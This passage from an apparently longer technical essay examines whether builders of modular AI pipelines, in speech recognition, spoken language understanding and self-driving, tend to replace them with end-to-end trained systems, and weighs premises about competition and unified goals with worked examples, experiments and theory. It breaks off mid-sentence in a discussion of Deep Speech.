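# From modular AI pipelines to end-to-end trained systems: what the record shows about whether builders unify composite systems

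## Pipelines, end-to-end systems and the argument from their history

Engineers can build a computer system for a job with several steps by making a separate part for each step and connecting the parts, or they can train the whole system at once on examples of the finished job. Builders of speech recognisers, machine translators and self-driving cars started with separate parts and later replaced much of that machinery with systems trained as a whole. Since 2024, builders of AI agents, which are language models that use tools in a loop to carry out a task, have argued over a similar choice between one agent and several that share the work. One can read the older history as a forecast that builders will tend to unify AI systems made of many parts, and that the goals of those systems will become unified too.

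Engineers can build a voice assistant as a pipeline of separate parts or as one network trained end to end. Suppose a user says "set an alarm for 5 p.m." In the older pipeline design, a speech recogniser turns the sound into text, a language parser turns the text into a structured request (area: productivity; intent: set an alarm; time: 5 p.m.), and an action chooser matches the request to a command for the clock. *From Audio to Semantics* (Haghani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2018), a paper from Google, called the recogniser and parser the conventional design and noted that engineers typically optimise the two independently. In the newer design, one network turns the sound into the action. Researchers had simple versions by 2018, such as the system in *Towards end-to-end spoken language understanding* (2018), which went from a numerical description of the sound straight to the user's intent.

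A *module* is a part of a system that has its own task and that engineers build or train separately from the rest. An *interface* is what one part passes to the next. In the older assistant, the interfaces were the transcript and then the structured request. A *pipeline* is a chain of modules in which each passes its output to the next through an interface that the designers fixed in advance. *Composite system* is the broader term for any AI system with several distinguishable parts, whether a pipeline or a group of agents.

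Each module in a pipeline receives only the information that the previous module passes on. Suppose a speech recogniser gives "5 p.m." a probability of 51% and "9 p.m." 49%. The parser receives the words "5 p.m." without the probabilities, so it has no sign that "9 p.m." was almost as likely. *Revisiting the Boundary between ASR and NLU* (2021) describes this weakness (ASR is automatic speech recognition, NLU natural-language understanding) and a fix in which the recogniser passes on a list of its best guesses instead of one. This gives the parser more information, but the system is still a pipeline.

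### Training a part and training a whole

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called weights; the networks that Haghani and colleagues compared had between 84 and 97 million. To train one, engineers choose a *loss function*, a formula that compares the network's output with the right answer and gives a single number, which is higher when the output is worse. The *gradient* of the loss has one entry per weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight alone rose slightly. If the loss is 2.00 and would fall to 1.98 when a weight rises by 0.01, the entry for that weight is −0.02 ÷ 0.01 = −2, and the training program raises the weight slightly. The program adjusts all the weights at once in this way and repeats the process over many examples.

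The recogniser *r* has weights *a*, and the parser *p* has weights *b*. The sound is *x*, the correct transcript is *t* and the correct request is *y*.

- Separate training: choose *a* to make L₁(r(x), t) small, and choose *b* to make L₂(p(t), y) small.
- Joint training: choose *a* and *b* together to make L(p(r(x)), y) small.

*End-to-end training*, or joint training, means adjusting all the learned parts of a system together by one measure of the final output. When a speech recogniser is trained separately, its loss scores only the transcript, not the request the system extracts from it. Haghani and colleagues give the example "Set an alarm at two o'clock", where an error on "an" is harmless but an error on "two o'clock" ruins the result. The recogniser's loss penalises both errors similarly, while the joint loss is low whenever the request comes out right.

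The final loss *L* can change the recogniser's weights *a* only if the gradient can pass back through the interface. If *z* is whatever crosses the interface, the chain rule gives ∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂z × ∂z/∂a. This works when *z* is a list of ordinary numbers. But if *z* is a string of words, a tiny change in the weights nearly always leaves the words unchanged, so ∂z/∂a is zero and the recogniser gets no correction. Engineers therefore have to change the interface or find a way round it. *Do as I mean, not as I say* (2021) cites earlier work in which researchers replaced the single best transcript with a neural-network interface so that they could train both modules jointly. In one of their designs, Haghani and colleagues kept the predicted letters and passed the gradient back through them, which they say ties the two stages together only "weakly".

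A system can have several parts and still count as trained end to end. Waymo's driving software is an example, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

### Four meanings of "unifying a system"

Engineers do not use the term "end-to-end" consistently. *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, a 2023 survey by Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, notes that the term "lacks distinction in many ways" and lists eight things it might mean in that field alone. These include one joint model that need not distinguish separate components, joint training on a single objective, training from scratch without earlier models, and doing without outside aids such as pronunciation dictionaries. "Unifying" is also ambiguous, and at least four of its meanings matter for the argument from history.

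Builders can replace a hand-specified interface with a learned one. Training then determines what the numbers passed between the parts represent, where a designer might have specified that the parser receives English words. Builders can also train the parts jointly, as defined above, or replace several networks with one. In the strictest case, the result is a *single model*, one network that maps raw input to final output with no separately specified parts. A system can also have a *unified goal*, meaning that one consistent set of aims, rather than separate aims for its parts, explains the behaviour of the whole. Interfaces, training and the number of networks are facts about how people built the system, whereas an observer infers a goal from what the system does.

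The table uses four invented systems that haggle in an online market. Each is unified in one of these ways and in no other.

| Invented system | Learned interface | Joint training | One network | Unified goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers train a network to compress any message into 64 numbers, then freeze it. A buyer network and a seller network, each trained apart, receive messages only as those numbers. | yes | no | no | no |
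| A buyer network and a seller network exchange prices in pounds. Engineers adjust both together until the haggling as a whole resembles records of human haggling. | no | yes | no | no |
| One general-purpose language model plays buyer and seller by turns, under two written instructions, and passes offers on a fixed form. Nobody trains it on the deals. | no | no | yes | no |
| A message reader, a price forecaster and a handwritten bidding rule come from three suppliers and exchange fixed forms. Together they buy as cheaply as they can. | no | no | no | yes |

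Training a system on a single loss does not guarantee that its parts will work toward the same goal in operation. In the jointly trained pair, one loss shaped every weight, but the buyer network pushes the price down and the seller network pushes it up, because buyers and sellers do so in the records.

Real systems mix these features more than toy examples do. A model trained on raw sound also learns its own internal representations, and joint training is easier where the interface is already numerical. But the features can be separated in practice. Haghani and colleagues tested several end-to-end designs of similar size on requests to Google Home, a smart speaker, with 24 million utterances for training and 16,000 for testing. The "direct" design went from sound to request. The "joint" design produced the transcript and then the request in one output. The "multitask" design shared its first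 half between two output stages, one for the transcript and one for the request. The "multistage" design kept recogniser and parser as successive networks with the weak tie described above. Compared with independently trained models, the best jointly trained design made 18% fewer errors in the details of a request, such as the time of the alarm, and did about as well on the area and the intent. An intermediate transcript, which is a representation chosen by people, was also crucial to quality, above all for those details.

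That experiment may have favoured text. The researchers produced the "correct" requests by running human transcripts through hand-written grammars, so a program could always compute the right answer from the words. A network that picked up useful information from tone of voice would get no credit for it.

### The argument

With these meanings apart, the argument from history goes as follows.

1. In several fields, builders replaced pipelines with jointly trained systems.
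2. They did so because joint training performs better under competition.
3. The same pressure acts on composites of general-purpose models, such as groups of AI agents.
4. A system that is unified in design has more unified goals.

Therefore builders will tend to unify composite AI systems, and the goals of those systems along with them.

The argument matters because some people think AI made of many limited services would be safer than one unified agent, as the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. If the argument is sound, such a system might be safe but not last, because builders would keep merging the services to get better results.

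The closest published version of the argument is in Richard Ngo's blog post *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Thinking Complete, 2019). Ngo predicted that modules with human-specified roles and interfaces would be "very uncompetitive" with learned ones, and noted that end-to-end training was already beating other approaches on simpler tasks. He said this was not an argument against advanced AI being modular. His claim about design is thus mainly about interfaces, and is weaker than a claim that builders will end up with one network. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes a related argument about competitiveness, that AI systems confined to advising people will be less efficient and less valuable than systems that act on their own. But that essay is about autonomy, and an autonomous system can have many parts.

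### What kind of argument it is

The argument from history is an induction from a few observed cases to a general tendency, so true premises would make its conclusion likelier without guaranteeing it. Three cases are few, and they are less independent than they look. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that attention-based encoder-decoder networks, one of the main families of end-to-end speech recogniser, first became popular in machine translation. In driving, *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes "large driving models" by explicit analogy with large language models. If one technical idea spread through three neighbouring fields, the record is closer to one observation than to three. Selection bias is also a problem, because fields become textbook examples of the shift by having shifted, while fields where pipelines kept working attract few surveys announcing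 a change.

This kind of induction needs a causal explanation to be more than pattern-spotting, and premise 2 is meant to provide one. A handful of cases can support a broad rule if joint training wins for reasons that apply to any system with parts, but even a dozen would not support conclusions about agents if those reasons were specific to speech or driving.

The argument also depends on all four premises, so doubts about each one compound, and it is worth testing them one at a time. Someone who gives premise 1 a probability of 80%, and each later premise 80% if the earlier ones hold, should give all four together 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The half of the conclusion about design needs only premises 1 to 3, which together come to about 51%. The conclusion could be more probable than these figures, because it could be true for some other reason.

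### What would count against each premise

Premise 1 is a historical claim, and the evidence against it would be fields in which builders kept their pipelines, or unified a system and then split it again. Nebot and Berrio Perez write confidently of a "decisive architectural transition" in cars by 2024–2025. The voice mode of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a real counterpart to the assistant described at the start of this section, and it provides evidence both for and against the premise.

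The original version of ChatGPT's voice mode was a pipeline of three models, one to transcribe speech, one to write a reply and one to speak it. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), it took an average of 5.4 seconds to respond when GPT-4 wrote the reply, and GPT-4 received no information about the speaker's tone or the background noise. OpenAI replaced the pipeline with GPT-4o, one network trained end to end across text, images and audio, which could respond to sound in an average of 0.32 seconds. This change is a small example of premise 1. In July 2026, however, OpenAI split the system again. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes a voice model that listens and speaks continuously and delegates searches and harder questions to a separate model, which was GPT-5.5 at launch. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that the two models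 share the conversation's context but OpenAI runs them separately.

On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the split system scored 84.2% in OpenAI's own evaluation, against 45.3% for the single-model voice mode it replaced. The gap is weak evidence for splitting, because the new system also used a newer reasoning model. OpenAI's decision to replace a single model already in service with two is better evidence. However, the new system kept listening and speaking together in one network rather than returning to the old chain. Anyone counting cases for premise 1 has to decide whether this is another unification, a reversal, or some of each.

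Premise 2 would be weaker if the advantage of joint training disappeared once a pipeline got the same data and computing power, or if builders had switched for other reasons. They may have, since Prabhavalkar and colleagues list benefits of end-to-end recognisers besides accuracy, including simpler decoding, a smaller memory footprint, lower power consumption and quicker development for new languages. Those are competitive advantages too, but a memory saving that is decisive on a phone may matter little in a data centre full of agents. The premise also has some direct experimental support. *End-to-End Spoken Language Understanding* (2022) compared the two designs on French voice commands, with test speech recorded in a real smart home. The end-to-end system was better than the pipeline at working out what the speaker wanted, although it was worse at transcribing the words. This is the result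 to expect if the final loss has the effect described in premise 2, but it comes from one narrow task with little training data.

Premise 3 extends the argument from fields where it has a record to agent systems, where it has hardly any. A recogniser or a parser does one task, and its output can be scored against a right answer. The parts of an agent system are general-purpose models that often pass each other written instructions, and it is hard to define a loss function for a task like "research this market". When different companies own the models, gradients cannot pass between them. Compute-matched comparisons, which give one agent and a group of agents the same budget, could provide evidence against the premise if the groups did as well or better. Evidence could also come from builders who value being able to replace a part. OpenAI says it will keep moving GPT-Live to newer models as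 they appear. If it had trained the voice model jointly with GPT-5.5, each swap would presumably have required more training.

Premise 4 is the only one on which the history of speech recognition has no direct bearing, because researchers did not ask what goals components such as parsers had. The premise would fail if jointly trained systems had parts that work against each other, like the haggling pair in the table, or if no consistent set of aims explained what a single model does across different situations. It would also lose much of its interest if composite systems commonly had unified goals already, because unifying the design would then change little. GPT-Live offers slight evidence for the premise. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) states that delegated work "will reflect the safety training of the underlying model", so a user who talks to one voice may get behaviour that comes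 from two separate courses of training. The card does not show whether the two ever produce conflicting behaviour, because its evaluations cover GPT-Live with delegation switched on and do not compare the voice model's conduct with that of the model behind it.

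## Why training a system as a whole can beat building its parts separately, and when it does not

According to premise 2 of the argument from history, builders gave up their pipelines because jointly trained systems performed better. Some of the reasons to expect better performance from joint training apply to any system with parts. Errors accumulate along a pipeline, information is lost at the interfaces between modules, and builders improve each module by a measure that may not match the final result. Equally general reasons favor keeping the parts separate, mostly concerning data, the mechanics of training, and maintenance.

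### Errors that accumulate

A pipeline of three stages, each of which handles 95% of its inputs correctly, succeeds 0.95³ ≈ 85.7% of the time if the stages fail independently and any failure ruins the result. With ten such stages, it succeeds about 60% of the time.

Success rates in real systems will differ from these figures. If all three stages failed on the same difficult inputs, the pipeline would succeed 95% of the time, and if no two ever failed together, it would succeed 85%. Some errors are harmless, like a misheard "an" in a request for an alarm. A module may also do worse inside a pipeline than in its own test. If engineers train and test a parser on correct transcripts, its score of 95% is a poor guide to how it will handle a recogniser's mistakes.

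Errors can also compound inside a single network that turns sound into a request, because it still has to do something like the work of the separate stages. Compounding alone is therefore not an argument for joint training. Joint training helps because it adjusts the later layers to the earlier layers' actual output, including its mistakes, and pushes the earlier layers towards mistakes that do little harm later. Engineers can get the first benefit in a pipeline too, by training the parser on the recogniser's own transcripts.

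### Information lost at the interface

Suppose a speech recogniser, using sound alone, gives one word a probability of 0.55 and another 0.45, and passes on only the first. A later module can use the rest of the conversation, which favours the second word by 0.8 to 0.2. If the two words were equally common to begin with, and sound and context are independent sources of evidence, the two can be combined by multiplying, which gives 0.55 × 0.2 = 0.11 for the first word and 0.45 × 0.8 = 0.36 for the second. The probability of the second word is then 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.11), or about 77%. The recogniser's choice was probably wrong, but the later module can't correct it because it never received the second word.

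The general principle is the *data processing inequality*, a theorem of information theory. Call the correct answer *Y*, everything the first module received *C*, and the message it passes on *M*. The mutual information I(Y;C) measures how much, on average, learning *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. If the module makes *M* from *C* and nothing else, then

I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

In words, processing a signal cannot add information about the answer. If *C* determines the answer to a yes-or-no question and *M* leaves both answers equally likely, the module has lost one bit. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) applies the inequality to groups of AI agents, and its proof of what the inequality implies for errors also holds for pipelines. Anyone who has *C* can generate *M* from it and apply the best rule for *M*, so the lowest error rate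 achievable from *C* is never higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

The inequality applies to the best possible use of the input, and a real network may use a long, noisy input so badly that a short summary would serve it better. The two sides are also equal whenever *M* keeps everything in *C* that bears on the answer. For example, a transcript can omit the speaker's tone without loss if tone is irrelevant to setting an alarm. The inequality also applies inside a single network, where each layer computes its output from the layer before. A jointly trained network can therefore still lose information, but the final loss function influences what it discards. In a pipeline, the designer makes that choice in advance.

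Passing on a list of the recogniser's best guesses, the fix mentioned earlier, recovers some of the loss without joint training. Given both words and their scores, the later module can do the multiplication above and choose the second word. Some loss usually remains, because a list of two words leaves out the third candidate and the speaker's tone. Lists also grow quickly. A sentence with ten doubtful words and two candidates for each has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible versions. Classical speech recognisers dealt with this by searching. Prabhavalkar and colleagues describe them as having separate acoustic and language models and a search procedure based on Bayes' decision rule, which calls for one overall decision that uses all the available knowledge. Builders can therefore postpone a system's decisions and still train its parts separately.

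### Modules that improve while the system gets worse

Because the models in a pipeline have separate loss functions, a change can also make one model better by its own test but make a later model worse. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call such a change a *self-defeating improvement* if the later model is still worse after engineers retrain it on the new input.

Wu and colleagues' main experiment used a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model estimated distances from a pair of cameras using *disparity*, the amount a point shifts between the left and right images, which is larger for nearer objects. A fixed program turned the estimates into a three-dimensional cloud of points, and separate detectors searched the cloud for cars and pedestrians. The researchers compared a baseline distance model, trained to minimise errors in depth, with one trained to minimise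 errors in disparity. The second had a lower average disparity error, 1.21 against 1.28. They then retrained two types of detector on each distance model's output.

| Detector (average precision in 3D, higher is better) | Baseline distance model | "Improved" distance model |
|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
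| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |

The falls for cars are small, about a point each, but they have a plausible cause. The new distance model's loss function rewarded accuracy at short range, so the model was more accurate within 20 metres and less accurate beyond, and most of the cars were far away.

The drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is odder, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the distance estimates had improved. Wu and colleagues traced the drop to the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians whose point clouds were now noisier. When they trained the detector, Point-RCNN, on nearby pedestrians only, the new distance model raised precision from 30.53 to 34.20, still slightly below the 34.42 that the original combination had reached.

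Joint training would probably help with cars, because the detectors' errors would correct the distance model directly. But the car detector needs that model to be accurate far away, while the pedestrian detector needs it to be accurate close by. Wu and colleagues warn that backpropagation, the usual method for passing corrections back through a system, is no panacea when later tasks have conflicting objectives. Someone still has to decide how much each detector counts. Their fix for pedestrians was to change one module's training data, without joint training.

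Engineers had met this sort of problem before Wu and colleagues measured it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) drew on Google's experience to describe *entanglement*, in which a change to one input or model alters the behaviour of everything connected to it. They summarized this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything." One of their examples is a group of models whose errors partly cancel. Suppose a program averages the readings of two thermometers, one reading two degrees high and the other two degrees low. The average is correct, but fixing only one thermometer would make the average one degree too high or too low. Sculley and colleagues describe a similar "improvement deadlock" in systems where engineers have stacked one correcting model on another, and improving any one model's accuracy makes the whole system less accurate.

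Entanglement is a problem for pipelines because their builders expect to improve one module at a time. A jointly trained network is at least as entangled, and Sculley and colleagues apply their slogan, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", to the inputs and settings of a single model too. But builders of a jointly trained network avoid the deadlock in which improving one module makes the whole system worse, because they retrain everything together and check the final result. This is an advantage if they have the resources to do it.

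*Optimas* (2025) describes a method between training a system as a whole and building its parts separately. Each component keeps its own measure of success, but that measure is learned. The program takes two candidate outputs from a component, runs the rest of the system several times on each, and averages the final scores for each candidate. It then trains the component's measure to rank the candidates in the same order as those averages. Improving a component by this measure should then improve the whole system, without the need to pass gradients between components. The method requires many extra runs of the system, and the measures need updating as the components change.

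### When parts need less data

Builders who divide a task can also collect training examples for each step, with an *intermediate label* that gives the step's correct output. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) argued that this can enormously reduce the data needed when a system must almost never fail. "Semantic abstraction" is their term for building a system from modules with clear meanings, such as a vehicle detector. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

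Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua start from the number of examples needed to check a finished system. To confirm that it fails at most once in a million uses, testers need on the order of a million examples, because a much smaller test would probably show no failures even if the true rate were twice as high. In general, the number is of order 1/ε, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. An end-to-end system can't be checked with substantially fewer examples, and they think training it would take several orders of magnitude more.

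Now suppose that a dangerous failure requires several things to go wrong at once. The camera module misses a car, the radar module misses it too, and the car is in a dangerous position. If these events are roughly independent, their probabilities multiply. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua allow some dependence through a factor *c*, so that for *T* events

P(all occur) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × … × P(z_T).

If three events each have a one-in-a-million probability and *c* = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. By their formula, roughly 16 million examples in which none of the three events occurs would support the one-in-a-million figures with 95% confidence, while testing the whole system directly would need something like 10¹⁸ examples. Multiplying probabilities favours the modular system here, unlike in the three-stage chain, because a set of backups fails only if every part fails, while a chain fails if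 any part does.

The assumptions are demanding. Builders need labels for each event, the failure must require all the events together, and the events must be nearly independent. Suppose three detectors fail only in thick fog, which is present in one example in 100,000, and each then independently misses one car in ten. Each detector has an overall failure rate of one in a million, but all three fail together with probability 10⁻⁵ × 0.1³ = 10⁻⁸, ten billion times the 10⁻¹⁸ that full independence would give. The bound for the whole system also includes failures that happen even when every module works. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume these are close to negligible and give a tyre exploding as an example. Failures caused by an object that nobody built a module to detect would also count, and measuring the rate of such failures again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

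Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, study how many training examples a learner needs to predict the last output of a rule applied *T* times in a row, each time to a sequence that includes its own earlier outputs, as when a language model writes one word after another. If the examples include every intermediate step, the number needed does not grow with *T*. If they include only the last output, the growth depends on the kind of rule and can be almost anything from none to proportional to *T*. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows that in the worst case the learner needs at least on the order of (dT + log(1/δ))/ε examples, where *d* measures how varied the possible one-step rules are, δ is the tolerated chance that training goes wrong, and ε is the tolerated error rate.

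Intermediate labels do not always help, however, because an intermediate step can be harder to learn than the final output. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) constructs rules whose first output is an arbitrary 0 or 1 for each of *D* inputs and whose second output is always 0. Learning the first step reliably takes at least *D*/2 examples, while learning the final output takes none. The case is artificial, but the French voice-command experiment in the previous section suggests that the same can happen in practice. All this theory also assumes that every step uses the same rule. A recogniser followed by a parser does not meet that assumption, so the theory supports conclusions about pipelines only by analogy.

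### Training can stall

Training a network only on its final output may give it too little guidance to learn, even with unlimited data. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) demonstrated this with small images, each containing one line that sloped up or down. The network received several images at once and had to work out whether the number of downward slopes was even or odd. Trained on the final answer alone, it learned the task for one or two images but failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When the researchers also scored its reading of each slope, it found a good solution within 2,500 steps.

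Misreading one slope flips the final answer, so until the network reads most of the slopes correctly, the answer gives almost no indication of which weights to change. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah proved, for a simplified version of the task, that the useful part of the gradient shrinks exponentially as the number of images grows. Their successful method used the final loss and the intermediate loss together, so the experiment is better evidence for intermediate labels than for training modules in isolation.

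Glasmachers (2017), in *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, found a related problem in stacks of identical modules. Each module had 94 weights and the trivial task of copying one of ten symbols from its input to its output through a narrow middle layer. The training effort grew roughly tenfold with every module he added. With five modules, eight of ten runs had not finished after a billion gradient computations.

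In another experiment, Glasmachers had a simulated robot plan five moves across a small grid. One module predicted the effects of moves and another chose them. Each could learn easily when the other's job was already handled, but when he trained both at once, the robot learned the task in only 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, it settled into turning on the spot, which avoided penalties. Choosing good moves required good predictions, which the predictor could learn only from moves that explored the grid. Training the predictor first, on random moves, solved the problem.

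Glasmachers called his examples "somewhat contrived" and left open whether the limits would appear in real tasks. OpenAI was able to train GPT-4o end to end, a far more complicated task than copying ten symbols, as in his experiments. The experiments are still a reason to expect that joint training will need help in some systems, from either intermediate labels or modules trained beforehand.

### Faults, reuse and the division of labour

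If a voice assistant built as a pipeline sets an alarm for the wrong time, an engineer can read the transcript to see whether the speech recogniser or a later module made the mistake. A network that goes straight from sound to action produces no transcript to check. Keeping named modules inside a jointly trained system may not solve this problem because, as Glasmachers points out, nothing in end-to-end training forces a module to keep the role its designer intended.

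But the advantage is smaller for learned modules than for ordinary software. Engineers can safely replace a conventional module if the new one meets the same specification, but Wu and colleagues note that learned models lack such a specification. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examines an image-captioning system in which an object detector might, for instance, wrongly list a computer. The boundaries between the components' responsibilities were unclear, and correcting one component's output did not guarantee a better caption. Separate tests help engineers find bad modules quickly, but engineers still need to test the whole system.

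Separately built modules can also be reused. A company that supports five languages and four tasks can build five recognisers and four parsers, nine modules in all, if the parsers accept a common form of text. Training a separate end-to-end system for each combination would require twenty systems. One large network might cover all twenty combinations, but then any change to it could affect every language and task. Sharing modules also carries a risk. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that use a model's output without telling its owners, who may then unknowingly damage those teams' systems by improving the model.

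Large organisations may keep the parts separate for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, and Wu and colleagues list several. A cloud provider may own a model and not let its customers change it. Engineers may update a personalisation model every few hours, which would be impractical for a large language model. One model may feed hundreds or thousands of others, which makes it hard to weigh the competing corrections from them. Some useful components, such as certain decision trees, have no gradient.

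### Conditions that favour joint training

Joint training is possible only if one builder controls the learned parts and can pass corrections between them. When it is possible, it should outperform training the parts separately under the following conditions.

1. **The system has one final output that builders can measure.** A single loss can then stand in for what they want, and the mismatches between modules' separate measures disappear. The condition fails if users want several things from the system that conflict, or if nobody can score the result reliably.
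2. **Builders have plenty of examples that pair inputs with correct final outputs.** Prabhavalkar and colleagues attach this proviso to the benefits of learning directly from data in speech recognition. The advantage shifts towards parts when such pairs are scarce and labels for the intermediate steps are cheap, or when the final output gives too weak a signal for training to start.
3. **The cost of opaque failures is tolerable.** Builders must be able to accept errors that they cannot trace to a part, and to test the whole system again after each change. A wrong word in a dictated message is easier to accept than an unexplained crash.

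These conditions make premise 2 testable. If builders kept their pipelines in a field that met all three, performance would be a weaker reason to unify than the premise implies. If they unified a system that met none, they probably had some other reason, and the case would fit the historical pattern without supporting the premise.

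## Speech recognition

Speech recognition is well suited to joint training because builders can score the output by counting wrong words, large companies hold thousands of hours of transcribed speech, and most errors do little harm. Even so, eleven years passed between an influential end-to-end method of 2006 and Google's report in 2017 that an end-to-end recogniser had beaten its production system. That recogniser still used a separate language model.

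The usual measure is the *word error rate*, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If a speaker says "set an alarm for five" and the recogniser outputs "set alarm for nine", one word is missing and another is wrong, so the rate is 2 ÷ 5 = 40%.

### The classical recogniser

The classical recogniser compares possible sentences. If *X* is the sound and *W* is a sequence of words, it looks for the *W* that maximises

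p(X|W) × p(W).

The first factor is the probability of the sound given the words, and the second is the probability of the words before anyone hears the sound. By Bayes' rule, their product is proportional to p(W|X), the probability of the words given the sound. "I scream" and "ice cream" sound almost alike, so the first factor is about the same for both. After "a bowl of", however, the second factor is much higher for "ice cream".

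| Part | What it does | How engineers make it | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acoustic features | Describe each short slice of sound, or *frame*, by a few dozen numbers | By hand | None of its own |
| Acoustic model | Gives the probability of the frames for a string of phonemes (distinct speech sounds) | Training on transcribed speech | Probability of the frames, or how well it identifies the sound in each frame |
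| Pronunciation dictionary | Spells each word in phonemes, such as "n ay f" for "knife" | Mostly by hand | None of its own |
| Language model | Gives p(W) | Training on text, often by counting short word sequences | Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words it is choosing between |
| Decoder | Searches for the best sentence | By hand, with a few adjustable settings | Word error rate |

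The acoustic model must allow for differences in speaking speed. A *hidden Markov model* does this by representing each phoneme as a short chain of states, often three. At every frame the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it stays longer in the same states when a vowel is drawn out. Each of these transitions has a probability, and so does each frame given the state. Multiplying these probabilities along one route through the states gives the joint probability of that route and the frames, and adding up the results for all routes gives p(X|W).

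In *Listen, Attend and Spell*, Chan, Jaitly and colleagues (2015) argued that one reason to replace these parts was that they were trained separately, each with a different objective. However, the objectives were less mismatched than this suggests. Prabhavalkar and colleagues point out that a language model's perplexity correlates well with the word error rate, so improving the language model usually improved the system. Engineers also learned to finish training the acoustic model with *sequence discriminative training*, which compares whole competing transcripts and comes close to optimising the word error rate itself.

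### Neural networks inside the old frame

Neural networks improved the classical recogniser long before they replaced it. In a *hybrid* system, a neural network scores the frames inside the acoustic model and everything else stays the same. *RWTH ASR Systems for LibriSpeech* (Lüscher, Beck and colleagues, 2019) records each step of building one at RWTH Aachen University. LibriSpeech contains 960 hours of audiobook recordings, with a "clean" test and a harder one called "other". With an older statistical acoustic model, the system got 8.4% of words wrong on the clean test. A neural acoustic model cut this to 4.4%, sequence discriminative training to 3.8%, and a neural language model to 2.6%. Rescoring the candidate sentences with a second, larger language model brought it to 2.3%.

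Each of those steps changed one module or its training, and each helped. Microsoft's researchers had the same experience with telephone conversations. According to *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (2017), error rates on Switchboard, the standard test, were stuck at around 15% in the mid-2000s, before neural networks brought them well below 10%. Microsoft's system combined several acoustic models and reached 5.1% through small improvements to all its components. Professional transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% in the company's test a year earlier, although IBM measured human performance separately and found that people still did better than its machines. A pipeline was therefore among the best speech recognizers in 2017, and its builders could still improve it one part at a time.

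### Connectionist temporal classification

The neural network in a hybrid system usually learns from frames labelled by an earlier recogniser, which has worked out which frames belong to which sound. *Connectionist Temporal Classification* (Graves, Fernández and colleagues, 2006) introduced CTC, a way to train on only the audio and its transcript. CTC works in four steps.

1. For every frame, the network gives a probability to each letter (or phoneme) and to an extra symbol called the *blank*.
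2. A fixed rule turns a string of frame labels into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. Writing the blank as "–", the ten-frame string "s – – e e – e e – –" becomes "see". Without the blank in the middle, the rule would merge the two e's into one.
3. Many strings produce the same text, so the program adds up the probabilities of all of them.
4. Training adjusts the weights to raise that total for the correct transcript.

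Suppose the transcript is "hi" and the sound has three frames. Five strings reduce to "hi": "hhi", "hii", "h–i", "hi–" and "–hi". Let the network give these probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| i | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| – | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The string "h–i" has probability 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.256. The other four, in the order above, have probabilities 0.192, 0.192, 0.024 and 0.024, and all five add up to 0.688. The loss is −ln 0.688, or about 0.37, and it falls towards zero as the total approaches 1. Nobody has to label the second frame as part of the "h" or the "i". Real recordings have far too many strings to list, but a standard algorithm sums their probabilities efficiently.

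One weakness of CTC is that it multiplies the label probabilities across frames, which treats each label as independent of the others given the audio. Chan and colleagues give the example of "triple a", which can also be written "aaa". A model that chooses each letter without regard to the others has trouble keeping to one spelling.

The early results were respectable but not decisive. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber, 2008) reported that a single CTC network misidentified 24.6% of phonemes on a standard test, about as many as the best combinations of several classifiers. Recognising phonemes is also only part of transcribing speech. Although CTC could have replaced the pipeline, Google's researchers first used it to improve one module. In *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition*, they used CTC to train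 acoustic models that still output phonemes or hidden Markov states.

### The pipelines lose their lead

*Deep Speech* (Hannun, Case and colleagues, 2014), from the Chinese internet company Baidu, describes a five-layer network trained with CTC to turn sound directly into letters. The network's error rate on the full version of the telephone test was 16.0%, against 18.4% for the best earlier published system, a hybrid. But it had 2,300 hours of conversations to train on. With only the 300 hours common in earlier research, its error rate was 25.9%, far worse than the hybrid's. The closest match in data was another hybrid, trained on 2,000 hours, with an error rate of 19.9%, so end-to-end training seemed to gain more from the extra speech. The comparison is less clean because the 16.0% result came from averaging four networks.

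Deep Speech also needed a language model. On its own, the network wrote "arther n tickets for the game" for "are there any tickets for the game", which is a reasonable account of the sounds. Hannun and colleagues therefore searched for the text *c* with the highest value of

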